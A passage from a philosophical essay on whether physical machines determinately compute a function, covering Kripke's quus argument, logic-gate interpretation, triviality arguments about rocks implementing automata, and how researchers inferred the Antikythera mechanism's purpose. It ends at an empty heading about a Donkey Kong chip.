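The ten-pulse conductor is a version of Stabler's own example. He would say that it computes identity, because it would also pass on eleven pulses if it continued to operate normally.

Buechner objected that the word "normally" already assumes the answer. If the device is meant to compute quidentity, then normal operation includes giving nothing for eleven pulses, and a device that passed on all eleven would need repair. Ramos-Díaz adds that the word has two senses. It can mean that a machine behaves as physical laws lead us to expect, which is as true of a broken calculator as of a sound one, or that it follows the right rule.

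A defender of Stabler could replace the word with a list of conditions: a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, a supply of three volts, no missing parts. Engineers often write such lists, and the list need not mention identity or addition. What the machine does under those conditions would then be a plain physical fact. But for the device to pass on eleven pulses, the list would have to include a longer-lasting conductor, and somebody has to decide to improve that part. They could equally well improve the cut-off at ten, so that it never wears out and never lets an eleventh pulse through.

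Several readers of a 2012 blog post on Kripke's argument by the philosopher Edward Feser, including a former programmer, thought that anyone who understands computers could settle the matter by looking at the wiring. If we found a calculator on an alien planet, one wrote, we could certainly work out whether it was adding or "quadding", that is, following the quus rule. They have a point. A machine with a circuit that makes it print 5 whenever either number is 57 or more is physically different from one without, and an engineer could spot the circuit before anyone had entered a number that large. Inspection can therefore rule out alternatives to addition that past outputs can't.

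No ordinary computer can add every pair of numbers, because it can store only a limited number of digits. An eight-bit register, for example, holds the whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the machine adds 200 and 100, the register can't hold 300, so it shows 44, which is 300 − 256. A programmer who wanted the ordinary sum would call this an overflow error, but one who wanted arithmetic that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock, would call it correct. They could disagree even if both had the complete circuit diagram and agreed on what every gate did.

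It also doesn't help to say that the machine is disposed to add but something interferes, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) rejects this idea for people who follow rules, because at least some of what interferes is a lasting part of the person. A calculator's limited memory is likewise as much a part of it as its adding circuit, unlike packing, which can be removed from around a glass.

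### Warren's conditions

Jared Warren offered a more elaborate answer to Kripke in 2020. It concerns what people mean by "+", but much of it would apply to machines. In *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, Guardo (2021) explains how Warren deals with numbers so long that a person would die before finishing the sum. The person is still disposed to do each step: add the two digits in a column, include any carry, write down a digit and move left. Warren calls these linked dispositions, taken together, a composite disposition to give the right answer. Guardo finds this promising, and it seems to help with multiplication too. If a circuit treats every digit in the same way and no part of it checks whether a number has reached N, there is a physical reason to describe it as a multiplier rather than a nultiplier. The ten-pulse conductor is a harder case because it needs no checking circuit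 to stop at eleven.

Warren also has to allow for mistakes. On his account, someone means addition by "+" if they are disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the share of other answers shrinks towards zero as they keep rechecking their work. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with the person's thinking.

Berg's *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025) gives a counterexample to the part about rechecking. It uses a rule that requires the quus answer on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and the ordinary sum on all the others. Someone who answers 125 every time breaks this rule on 25 of the first 100 attempts, but on fewer than 8% of the first million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. By Warren's test, this person's answers are as stable for this rule as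 for addition. Choosing addition because it fits all the answers would not solve the problem. If the best-fitting function were always the rule a person was following, nobody could ever make a mistake, because some function fits every slip exactly.

Guardo's own objection would remain even if Warren's conditions picked out addition every time. People have dispositions when they are drunk or exhausted as well as when they are sober and rested. Why should the sober ones determine what they mean? It would be circular to choose them because they give the right answers. For a calculator the answer is easy, because its makers chose the conditions in which it was to work, but this appeals to designers again, which Warren was trying to avoid.

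### Purposes without a designer

Warren answers the charge of circularity by appealing to evolution. Berg reports that, for Warren, normal situations are like those in which our mental abilities developed, so a lack of oxygen counts as interference but its presence doesn't. Some philosophers think that natural selection gives organs a purpose that nobody intended. If hearts exist today because they pumped blood in our ancestors, then a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks.

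Burgess doubts that natural selection can give an organ a purpose. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor designed it to do that. He holds that a Darwinian can say that a natural heart pumps blood, but not that it is for pumping blood. This seems too strict, since biologists and doctors readily tell healthy organs from diseased ones. One of Feser's readers observed that nobody would deny that a sick cow shows physical signs of illness.

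Even if selection creates purposes, they are too coarse to solve Kripke's problem. Feser reports Buechner's objection that for any program evolution might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. Animals that multiplied and animals that nultiplied would have had the same number of offspring, because none of them ever dealt with a number as large as N. Feser is open to the idea that nature contains purposes of its own, which could solve the problem, but he points out that a materialist who accepted this would be giving up the modern conception of matter.

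### Choosing the simplest function

Most people think nultiplication is a silly function and that the machine obviously multiplies, because multiplication is simpler. In the LessWrong thread about calculators, Ec429 similarly noted that arithmetic in general has a short description. A program for nultiplication is a program for multiplication with an extra line about N. When the outputs fit both functions equally well, simplicity can decide between them, because it gives Anna a reason to start with odds that favour multiplication.

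Kripke had considered this reply. According to Burgess, he complained that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would need interpreting and so would be open to the same doubts. Computer scientists have a measure, the length of the shortest program for a function, but that length depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which is small compared with a very long program but could easily be larger than one extra line.

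Burgess wonders how Kripke would respond to a different version, based on the work of David Lewis, in which some distinctions are natural in themselves, whatever people find simple. A few worked examples might then be enough to pick out multiplication, because nultiplication doesn't match any natural distinction. This would avoid the worry about human standards. Burgess can respond only with an incredulous stare, and it is hard to see how anyone could check which distinctions are natural.

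In practice, a preference for simple rules can also lead an observer to mistake a sound program for a broken one. Suppose an online shop charges a tenth of the price for delivery on orders under £50 and nothing on larger ones. Its program gives £4 for an order of £40 and £0 for an order of £60, as the owner intended. Like nultiplication, the rule changes at a threshold. An observer who prefers simple rules and allows for faults might conclude that the program takes a tenth of the price and breaks down at £50. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to decide how many exceptions to attribute to faults before accepting a more complicated rule, and that means deciding which outputs are malfunctions. Simplicity is a good guide to what people are likely to have built, but a program can follow a more complicated rule and still be correct, as the shop's does.

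### Is there anything to know?

Buechner's circle is about what we can know. Ramos-Díaz denies that the machine has a definite function that we are just badly placed to discover. He argues that if only physical facts about the device are allowed, we can know that neither "it computes identity" nor "it computes quidentity" is correct. Buechner's 2018 paper draws a similar line between weak scepticism, which allows that some source of evidence could justify a claim to knowledge, and strong scepticism, which rules out any such source. Buechner holds that Kripke's argument, applied to computers, goes beyond weak scepticism.

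The ten-pulse conductor supports them up to a point. Even if we knew every physical fact about the wire, including what it would do at any temperature and with any change to the copper, we still couldn't say whether its silence after eleven pulses was a failure. So the physical facts about a machine, taken alone, don't include what it is supposed to do.

There can still be a fact about whether a calculator is a broken adder or a sound machine that computes something else. Whether a guest is late depends on when the host expected them. A medical examination of the guest wouldn't reveal it, but everyone at the table can know that the guest is late. Similarly, what a calculator is for depends on people, and an engineer who reads the manual and tests the calculator can know that it is a broken adder. A sceptic can still doubt what the engineer means by "adder", but that is a doubt about meaning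 in general.

The visitors from both planets could also agree on a more modest description, based on the wire alone, that the conductor passes on at most ten pulses. But if we stop there, no machine computes addition, only some finite part of it. We also still need a standard of correctness. If someone drops a calculator and it then shows 0 for 13 × 14, its new behaviour also fits a finite table of answers, and that table is wrong only because the owner expected different answers.

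Buechner concludes, more alarmingly, that unless someone finds a way to tell a machine's normal steps from its breakdowns, we "may never know just what" ordinary computers are. Computer science textbooks define a computer as a physical machine for performing physical computations, but each event in a machine could be a normal step in computing one function or a breakdown in computing another. With two possible readings of each event, ten events allow 1,024 combined readings.

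*Computational Implementation* (2016) gives up the search for a non-circular definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. It treats the notion as primitive, arguing that most philosophically interesting concepts resist such definitions. People have managed to build and repair computers without one. But treating the notion as primitive does not explain what separates the multiplier from the nultiplier, so the approach is a better answer to Buechner's worry about understanding computers than to Kripke.

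### From calculators to minds

Feser extends the argument to brains. If nothing in a computer determines which program it runs, he reasons, then nothing in a brain does either. Brains have no human designer to ask. If God were the programmer, the meaning of our thoughts would lie in God's mind rather than ours, as the meaning of a sentence lies in its readers and not in the ink. Feser concludes that programs running in the brain cannot explain the human mind.

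Ramos-Díaz's argument requires people to differ from calculators. It must be a fact about us, not about an interpreter, that we add rather than quadd. He accepts this and argues that people follow definite rules, that no physical thing can do so by its physical properties alone, and that the human mind is therefore not wholly physical. But the sceptic in Kripke's book first used the quus example against people, and nothing about calculators shows that people are immune to it. Someone who is surer that brains are physical than that each person's meaning is fixed from within could draw a different conclusion. Berg, for example, defends the view that a community's agreement sets the standard for what its members mean. On that view, a person who answers 5 to 57+68 is mistaken for much the same reason as a calculator that does, because other people hold both to the rule for addition.

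Burgess, who is unsympathetic to functionalism, doubts that Kripke's argument applies to every version of it. Some functionalists define a belief or a pain by its typical causes and effects, without mentioning any program. Kripke thought his argument would apply to their view too, but Burgess can't see how a gap between abstract programs and imperfect machines would count against a theory that doesn't involve abstract programs.

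## Does the machine fix what its outputs mean, or does the reader?

The choice of which voltage stands for which value can change which function a machine computes, even when the machine is small enough for anyone to try every input in a few seconds. This problem doesn't arise in Kripke's examples, where he assumes that everyone agrees which number a machine has shown.

### One gate, two truth tables

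Consider a logic gate, one of the small circuits from which engineers build computers. It has two input wires and one output wire, and each wire carries either a low voltage or a high one, say 0 or 5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high. To do logic with the gate, people let one voltage stand for true (T) and the other for false (F), and they can do this in two ways:

| Voltages | If high means true | If high means false |
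|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low, high → low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high, low → low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high, high → high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If high means true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the circuit is an AND gate. If high means false, the output is true when at least one input is true, so it is an OR gate. Anna could try all four input combinations and measure every part of the circuit and still not know which gate a customer had ordered.

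The same thing happens with most gates. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, count twelve of the sixteen possible two-input gates that change their function when the code changes. The other four only copy or reverse one of their inputs. If people may choose a separate code for each wire, they have even more freedom. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. Of the eight ways to label the positions true and false, four make the device a version of AND and four a version of OR, with a "not" on some of the parts.

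Changing the code can also make an adder's answers wrong. Dewhurst's *Individuation Without Representation* (2016) discusses a device from the philosopher Oron Shagrir that adds two binary digits. It has a gate like the one above and a second gate whose output is high when exactly one input is high. If high means 1, then for 1+1 the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, giving 10, which is binary for 2. If high means 0, the same device gives 1 for 0+0, 2 for 0+1 and 3 for 1+1. Every answer is one too high, even when engineers chain such circuits together to add longer numbers. If the reader swaps the code for both the inputs and the output, a machine whose lights show on, off, off for 2+2 is also showing 3 for 1+1.

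### A rock that adds

Some philosophers have argued that the freedom to choose a code is almost unlimited. They offer triviality arguments, which aim to show that under a loose definition of implementation (the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out), almost any system carries out almost any computation. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known one in 1988. It concerns finite automata without inputs, each of which is just a set of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof:

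1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
2. Take the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these ranges do not overlap.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between two states and so runs through ABABABA.
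4. Let "a" mean that the rock is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let "b" mean that it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton step for step.

The argument works for any automaton. Someone could label four stages of the rock's morning "first 2 entered", "second 2 entered", "adding" and "showing 4", or label the last stage "showing 5" instead. If implementation required only a matching sequence, every object would add both correctly and incorrectly. Putnam himself used the argument against functionalism. He argued that if having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton, then a rock has a mind.

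John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Schweizer reports in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that Searle thought people could interpret the movements of the wall's molecules as a run of the WordStar word processor. But Searle considered another argument more basic, which Preston sets out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*. Alan Turing defined computation in terms of symbols such as 0 and 1, but someone who opens up a computer finds only physical states that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Syntax, Searle wrote, "is not the name of a physical feature, like mass or gravity", and something is a symbol only relative to an observer or user who treats it as one. So whether an object computes is also relative to an observer. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought that no definition could remove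 the need for someone to assign the symbols.

Preston agrees with Searle that computation depends on an assignment of binary digits to voltages, but holds that the designers made this assignment in the past. Whether an electronic device is computing therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching it or what they think it is doing. Preston compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on whether a central bank once gave it that status, which is an objective fact even though no chemist could find it in the paper. Two countries could have issued identical notes, one worth a dollar and the other five pounds. On this view, someone who reads the gate as OR can be mistaken if its makers assigned true to the high voltage. This seems a better account of ordinary calculators than Searle's, because users don't choose what a calculator computes each time they look at it.

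### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers thinks Putnam's proof fails because it concerns only what the rock happened to do. With slightly different weather, the rock might have left the range s₂ early and ended up in a state with no label. And if the automaton has other states, C and D, that don't come up in this run, nothing about the rock corresponds to the rule that D follows C. Chalmers therefore requires a physical system to satisfy a conditional for every transition in the automaton's specification: if the system were in a state that stands for C, it would go into one that stands for D.

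Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as the dial. We can label each of the object's states by its clock reading and dial setting. With the dial at 1, the successive clock readings stand for the states that the automaton goes through from its starting state. If this leaves out some of the automaton's states, we start again from one of them with the dial at 2, and continue until every state is represented. All the conditionals then hold, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to matter, since they can only follow a fixed course, as a wind-up toy does.

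A calculator takes inputs, and its specification covers what it should show for each one. The rock that "added" 2 and 2 would have gone through the same stages if the problem had been 2+3. That is enough to rule out correct computation, which also has to hold in cases no one has observed.

Even taking inputs into account does not settle which computation a machine performs. Chalmers considers two machines that always print 0. One does nothing else, while the other first works through a long test of whether the input is a prime number. If the first machine has a dial and a recorder that stores every input it has received, its states can be labelled so that it carries out the whole prime test, with every conditional satisfied. This is possible because the recorder puts the machine into a different state for each sequence of inputs, and each of those states can have whatever label the test requires.

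To exclude such cases, Chalmers writes the state of a machine as a list [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], like the digits in a register, and requires each item to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Each region must respond to the others as specified, for every combination of states they could be in. So a machine that adds in columns must have a physical carry in one place that affects the next column. Rocks, like almost all objects, lack the right parts for a complicated computation.

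Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker result than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited time, every open system goes through the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states in one run of its program. This may matter for consciousness if you doubt that a person's experience could depend on things that might have happened but did not. It does not show that the rock adds, because a trace covers only a single case.

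Schweizer objects that Chalmers's condition excludes too much. He imagines a man who carries out a procedure by hand and flips a coin before each step, following the rule only if it comes up heads. If he gets heads every time and reaches the answer, Schweizer says, he has implemented the procedure, although no law of nature guaranteed it. It seems better to say that the man produced a correct output by luck, since anyone deciding whether to rely on him again would want to know about the coin.

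None of this separates AND from OR, because the gate satisfies all four conditionals whether high means true or false. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir treats the fact that one system can implement several automata at once as a problem for Chalmers's theory. The problem is much smaller than Putnam's, since the choice is among a few functions rather than all of them, but choosing the wrong one still turns right answers into wrong ones.

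### Telling gates apart by their voltages

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account tries to explain what a computer is without mentioning what its states represent. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* (2012) describes a computer as an object whose function is to compute, and which we understand through its parts, their functions and their organisation. The parts include digits, which are voltages in an electronic computer, and processors, which take in strings of digits and produce new ones according to a rule. The rule depends only on the differences between digits, not on what they consist of, so water pressures could replace the voltages. Piccinini calls this medium-independence. A rock does not compute, because it has no processors that respond differently to the different stages of its morning. The account is unfinished, as Piccinini admits according to *Miscomputing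 Individualistically*, and because it relies on functions, Kripke's question about what makes something a malfunction applies to it too.

Dewhurst applies the account to the gate. He grants that nobody can say whether it is AND or OR until someone assigns meanings to the voltages, but he denies that we need to know this to say which computation it performs. A second gate could be the mirror image of the first, with an output that is low only when both inputs are low. Either gate could serve as an AND gate under a suitable code, but anyone with a voltmeter can tell them apart when they are in the same machine. For Dewhurst, this is enough to make their computations different, because the voltages determine the computation and the logical operation is a use that people make of it. His method distinguishes one gate from another, but it does not distinguish AND from OR in a single gate, and he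 does not claim that it does.

Another of Shagrir's devices shows an awkward consequence of this. It is a gate that is sensitive to three ranges of voltage: 0 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, and 5 to 10. Its output is in the top range if both inputs are, in the bottom range if both inputs are, and in the middle range otherwise. It is an AND gate if people count only voltages above 5 as 1, and an OR gate if they count everything above 2.5 as 1, even though the higher voltage means 1 in both cases. Dewhurst replies that the device really has three digits, and that grouping them into two is up to us. On this view, it performs a different computation from an ordinary two-digit gate, even when people use both to add.

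But if every physical difference counts, no two machines perform the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and is unsure how to respond, though he suggests that experts might decide which differences matter, as they do when they say that two people have the same kind of circulatory system. The result would be odd for anyone who wants to judge outputs, because two brands of calculator would never compute the same thing, and "it adds" would describe what we do with a calculator rather than what it computes.

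Fresco and Miłkowski think that Dewhurst gives up too much. They count two devices as computationally equivalent if they have the same number of digits, the same number of processing units, and the same relations between input and output digits. A small shift in the voltages makes no difference, and a gate that works by water pressure can be equivalent to an electrical one. But to compare those two gates, someone has to match pressures with voltages, which can be done in two ways. If either is allowed, a gate also becomes equivalent to its mirror image, because matching high in one with low in the other makes their tables identical. Fresco and Miłkowski avoid this by looking at the larger system that uses the gate, but they accept that the gate itself can still serve as AND or OR.

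Connecting the gate to a larger system could help settle what it computes. A bank might connect it to a vault so that turning a key sends a high voltage and a high output opens the door. The door then opens only if people turn both keys. A shop might connect an identical gate to an alarm so that a closed window sends a high voltage, an open window sends a low one, and a low output sets off the siren. The siren then sounds if either window is open. We would naturally say that the bank has an AND gate and the shop has an OR gate. Someone could still insist that the shop has an AND gate, which keeps the siren quiet only if both windows are closed, but they would agree with the shopkeeper about when the siren sounds and therefore about whether the alarm works. So the choice between AND and OR affects whether an output is correct when the output is a symbol that people can only read, but not when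 it opens a door or sounds a siren.

### A map and a mechanism

In 2026 the dispute returned in a debate about whether a computer could be conscious. If computation exists only under an observer's interpretation, it is unlikely to be what makes anyone conscious, since our own experience does not seem to depend on someone else's interpretation. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this argument confuses interpretation with implementation. Calling a transistor's voltage "1" is a convention, but once engineers have settled the circuit and its thresholds, whether that voltage switches the next transistor depends on the device and not on what the voltage is called.

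Under one proposal, a computational property must meet two conditions to belong to the system itself. It must stay the same when people rename the system's variables, as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the x and y axes. It must also consist in parts that constrain one another, so that changing one part has characteristic effects on the rest. A table of stored answers fails the second condition even if it gives the same outputs as a working network, because changing one entry would not have the effects that a similar change has in the network.

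Ma and Kanai separate three choices that people make when they describe a machine. The first is the choice of labels, which is arbitrary, and they concede that any property that depends on it is observer-relative. The second is the choice of the system's boundaries, the variables to measure and the interventions to try. Theory guides this choice, and experiments can show that it was a bad one. The third is the level of detail, which they think the system's own responses determine once the boundaries and interventions are set. Their main argument is that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because it can predict effects that do not occur.

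Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject this defence, which Kanai had summed up as "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that voltages act on one another whether or not anyone describes them. But they argue that saying two machines have the same organisation puts them in one class, and someone has to decide which features qualify a machine for that class. They do not think evolution can decide this for brains, because natural selection favours mechanisms that work, and the same mechanism will fit several computational descriptions. They conclude that computation does not happen in nature and is only a way of describing it.

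The argument about classes seems to prove too much. Triangles are also a class that people defined, but whether a given figure has three sides doesn't depend on people. Bishop and Nasuto make a stronger claim when they say that the physical facts do not settle how to divide up a machine's states. In Shagrir's three-range gate, for example, dividing the voltages at either 2.5 volts or 5 volts gives a rule that predicts every output correctly, so no experiment on the gate could show that either division was a mistake. Ma and Kanai could answer, much as Dewhurst does, that the gate's responses favour the finer description with three ranges. That may be enough for a theory of consciousness, but a person who wants to use the gate for logic would still have to know where to divide the voltages.

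The two papers agree that the labels on a machine's voltages depend on the observer. Bishop and Nasuto use the AND/OR gate to illustrate this, and Ma and Kanai give up any claim that depends on what people call the voltages. The papers disagree about whether what remains should be called "computation", but someone who wants to know whether a calculator's answer is right doesn't need to settle that question.

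### Readers who repair

Readers contribute more than labels. The sociologist of science Harry Collins described machines as "social prostheses" in the abstract of a talk for a 2013 software-testing conference. The testing blog DevelopSense reproduces the abstract. An artificial heart does not do exactly what a natural one did, and the rest of the body compensates. Collins argued that a computer that takes over a person's job likewise does not do quite the same job, and the people around it "repair" the difference. Software testers have to judge whether people will be happy to make those repairs, which takes more than checking that the mechanism works properly.

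Because of rounding, some twelve-digit calculators give 0.999999999999 for 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3. Most people read this as 1 and hardly notice doing so, but a child who had not learned about fractions might copy down all twelve nines. Whether the output is correct depends on the specification. If the calculator is meant to do exact arithmetic, the output is wrong, and people who read it as 1 have corrected it. If it is meant to keep twelve digits after each step, the output is right, and they have translated it into the answer to a slightly different question.

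Collins's point makes it harder to judge a machine by its correct outputs, because the person who reports an answer may have improved it. Readers who made enough repairs could get right answers from almost anything. But rounding 0.999999999999 to 1 is a small repair, and it doesn't mean the user did all the arithmetic.

### Who does the work?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to tell how much of the computation the reader is doing. Philosophers sometimes claim that a waterfall could be playing chess, because there must be some code that turns a chess position into a state of the water and turns the later state of the water into a good move. Aaronson asks how much computation it takes to apply the code. If a chess program that can consult the waterfall plays as well as the best ordinary programs while doing much less computation, the waterfall is contributing something.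 If the program would play just as well without the waterfall and with the same amount of computation, the translation is doing all the computation. Aaronson conjectures that the second case holds for any program that consults a waterfall.

Aaronson's test can be stated using the earlier formula for a correct output, D(H(E(x))) = f(x). It compares the work of encoding (E) and decoding (D) with the least work needed to compute f without the machine (H). If encoding and decoding require about as much work as computing f unaided, we shouldn't credit the machine with the answer.

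The rock fails because somebody had to know that 2+2 is 4 to label its last stage "showing 4". Ben, who cannot add 57 and 68, could not have written the label for that sum. But he can read 125 from a calculator, because he only needs to know ten numerals, which are the same for every sum.

The test needs some care over how capable the reader may be. Complexity theorists usually call a task easy if its cost grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Adding is easy by that standard. So if the reader may do anything easy, the reader can add, and even a good calculator seems to contribute nothing. Aaronson deals with this by requiring a translation that uses means too weak to solve the problem itself. For addition, we could require the reader to translate one digit at a time and never carry. Such a reader can copy a sum from a display but cannot work one out. (Chess raises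 a different difficulty. An ordinary board has a limited number of positions, so an unimaginably large table could list a move for each, and theorists ask instead how the cost grows on larger and larger boards.)

A code can be hard to guess and still pass the test. Stoica mentions fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data without revealing the data to anyone who inspects its circuits. The customer decrypts the result with a key. The same key works for every calculation, so it doesn't contain the answers, unlike the code in Putnam's labelling.

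Stoica also wrote a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes the results for all the other inputs from it. Stoica argues that the computer was carrying out all those computations at once. By Aaronson's test, those computations count as the machine's work only if the decoding takes less computation than running the program again for each input.

The physicist David Wolpert had a similar worry. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, he proves that no computer can answer every question about the universe correctly, and he did not want anyone to evade the proof by hiding part of the computation in how people read the machine. He therefore requires outputs to be "immediately and readily intelligible". To make this exact, he imagines a second computer and requires that people can ask it any yes-or-no question about the first one's output, such as whether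 it is 4, or whether it is either 4 or 5, without a third computer to translate. The second computer does not have to answer correctly. Under Aaronson's condition, a machine can get credit even when reading its output takes some work, as long as doing without the machine would take much more.

Wolpert also holds that an answer is "meaningless" without its question. A 4 on a display could answer "What is 2+2?" or "How many legs does a dog have?" He therefore counts the question as part of the output, and if only the user remembers it, that part of the user's memory counts as part of the computer. But his definition counts a prediction as correct if the answer is right, even if the computer misidentifies the question it was answering, so a prediction can be correct in his sense without any correct computation.

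### Several cheap readings

Aaronson's test asks whether the machine or the reader does the computing, which is enough to dismiss the rock, the wall and the waterfall. It can't be used to decide between readings that take equally little effort, such as reading a high voltage as true or as false. The adder whose sums come out one too large under the swapped code passes the test under either code, because it does the carrying in both cases and the reader can swap each digit with almost no effort. Wolpert's condition doesn't rule out either code, since someone can ask whether the output is 4 as directly under one as under the other.

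Simplicity does not help much here, although it counted against multiplication. AND and OR have equally short descriptions. Adding two numbers is a little simpler than adding them and then adding one, but the second function is useful for subtraction. A computer can subtract one number from another by flipping every binary digit of the number it is taking away, adding the result to the other number, and then adding one.

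The question rarely comes up with a pocket calculator, because the manufacturer has built the code into the case. When someone enters 2 + 2, the key marked 2 sets the voltages that stand for 2, and the display circuit turns the resulting voltages into a shape that people read as 4. Users can't change the code without relabelling the keys and rewiring the display, so they need to know only the numerals. But someone who removed the adding circuit from the case could read its voltages in two ways, one in which it adds correctly and one in which its answers are always one too high.

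## Can a stranger work out what an unknown machine computes?

People can work out what an unfamiliar machine computes without first knowing its task. Historians and engineers have largely done this with the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek bronze device that lay on the seabed for about two thousand years. They had no maker to ask, and they could not see any outputs because the device no longer ran.

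### The Antikythera mechanism

Sponge divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism in 1901 from a shipwreck near the island of Antikythera. It survives as 82 corroded fragments with 30 gears and scraps of Greek text. *Like Opening a Pyramid and Finding an Atomic Bomb* (Jones, 2018) describes how opinions about its purpose changed. In 1903 the naval officer Periklis Rediadis thought it was a kind of astrolabe, an instrument for working with the positions of stars. The philologist Albert Rehm soon argued that it was a planetarium, which displays the movements of the Sun, Moon and planets. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price also called it a planetarium in 1958, but a year later he thought it calculated calendar cycles.

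The gears offered a way to test these ideas. When a gear with 64 teeth drives one with 38, the smaller gear makes 64/38 turns for each turn of the larger, and gears on the same axle turn together. The American Mathematical Society's *The Antikythera Mechanism I* follows Price's plan from a gear that turns once a year to the pointer for the Moon:

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.3684.

The Moon goes round the zodiac about 13.3683 times a year. Ancient astronomers knew that 19 years contain almost exactly 235 lunar months, counted from one new moon to the next, and 254 trips of the Moon round the zodiac. Historians call this the Metonic cycle.

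Price chose the number 127 partly to fit the cycle. Most of the gears are incomplete, so investigators have to estimate their tooth counts. Haralambos Karakalos, who X-rayed the fragments in 1971, estimated 128 for this gear. With 128 teeth, the pointer would have gone round 256 times in 19 years and been about 38 degrees off after the first year. Later researchers have kept 127. But Price also changed two of Karakalos's other counts by about 10% to get results that made sense to him, and Jones reports that Karakalos had been right to within one tooth. Price came close to repeating Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge, because once someone has adjusted a count to fit a cycle, the fit is no longer evidence that the machine follows the cycle.

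Later investigators had better measurements and more to check them against. For *Decoding the Antikythera Mechanism* (2006), Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues made three-dimensional X-ray scans of the fragments. They measured the angle of each surviving tooth from the centre of its gear, then looked for the number of evenly spaced teeth that best fitted those angles. They used a similar method for the marks on the dials. In Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer*, Tony Freeth recalls estimating that the lower dial on the back had between 220 and 225 divisions. He chose 223 because Babylonian astronomers had found that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, the Saros cycle.

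This guess passed several tests that it could have failed. The spacing of the dial's symbols for solar and lunar eclipses matched the pattern of eclipses within a Saros cycle. Michael Wright, a museum curator, had already estimated that a large gear at the back had 223 teeth. According to Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets*, Rehm had found the numbers 19 and 223 in the text on one fragment in 1905–06.

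The gears also contain a number that would be hard to explain in any other way. The Moon's farthest point from the Earth, its apogee, moves slowly round the zodiac. The Moon returns to its apogee 239 times in 223 lunar months, so the two cycles together give the number of times that the apogee goes round in a year:

254/19 − (235/19) × (239/223) = 477/4237 ≈ 0.1126,

or about once in nine years. Since 477 is 9 × 53 and 53 is prime, an ordinary train of gears can produce exactly this rate only if some gear has a multiple of 53 teeth. It is awkward to divide a disc into 53 equal parts, so a maker would not choose the number without a reason. Wright had estimated that one of the crucial gears had 53 teeth. Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism*, note that the Metonic and Saros cycles can explain the tooth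 counts of all the surviving gears except one.

Freeth also unexpectedly read the word "NEMEA" on a small dial that the researchers had taken for part of the calendar. Alexander Jones recognised it as a reference to the Nemean Games. The dial tracks athletic festivals, including the Olympics. An investigator who had accepted only astronomical functions would have missed this one.

Researchers still disagree about the front of the device. Inscriptions there mention the planets, but almost none of the gears that would have moved them survive. In *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021) base a reconstruction on two numbers in the inscriptions, 462 for Venus and 442 for Saturn. They derive the other planets' missing periods by assuming that the designer wanted accurate cycles that needed few gears. They also add a pointer for the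 places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, though they acknowledge that no direct physical evidence supports it. In 2018, Jones had written that the evidence could not establish any particular reconstruction of the planetary gears.

Researchers disagree even about how many holes were under the calendar ring. Freeth and colleagues estimated in 2006 that there were 365, one for each day of the Egyptian year. *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism* (2024) puts the number at about 354, give or take 1.5, and calls 365 "not plausible" under its assumptions. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so the ring may have shown a lunar calendar instead. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) keeps the figure of 365. It notes that people using a modern replica kept forgetting to move the ring by a day every four years, and argues that the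 device must have had a dial to remind them. Their forgetting is evidence for such a dial only if the maker cared about the same inconvenience.

### A chip running Donkey Kong

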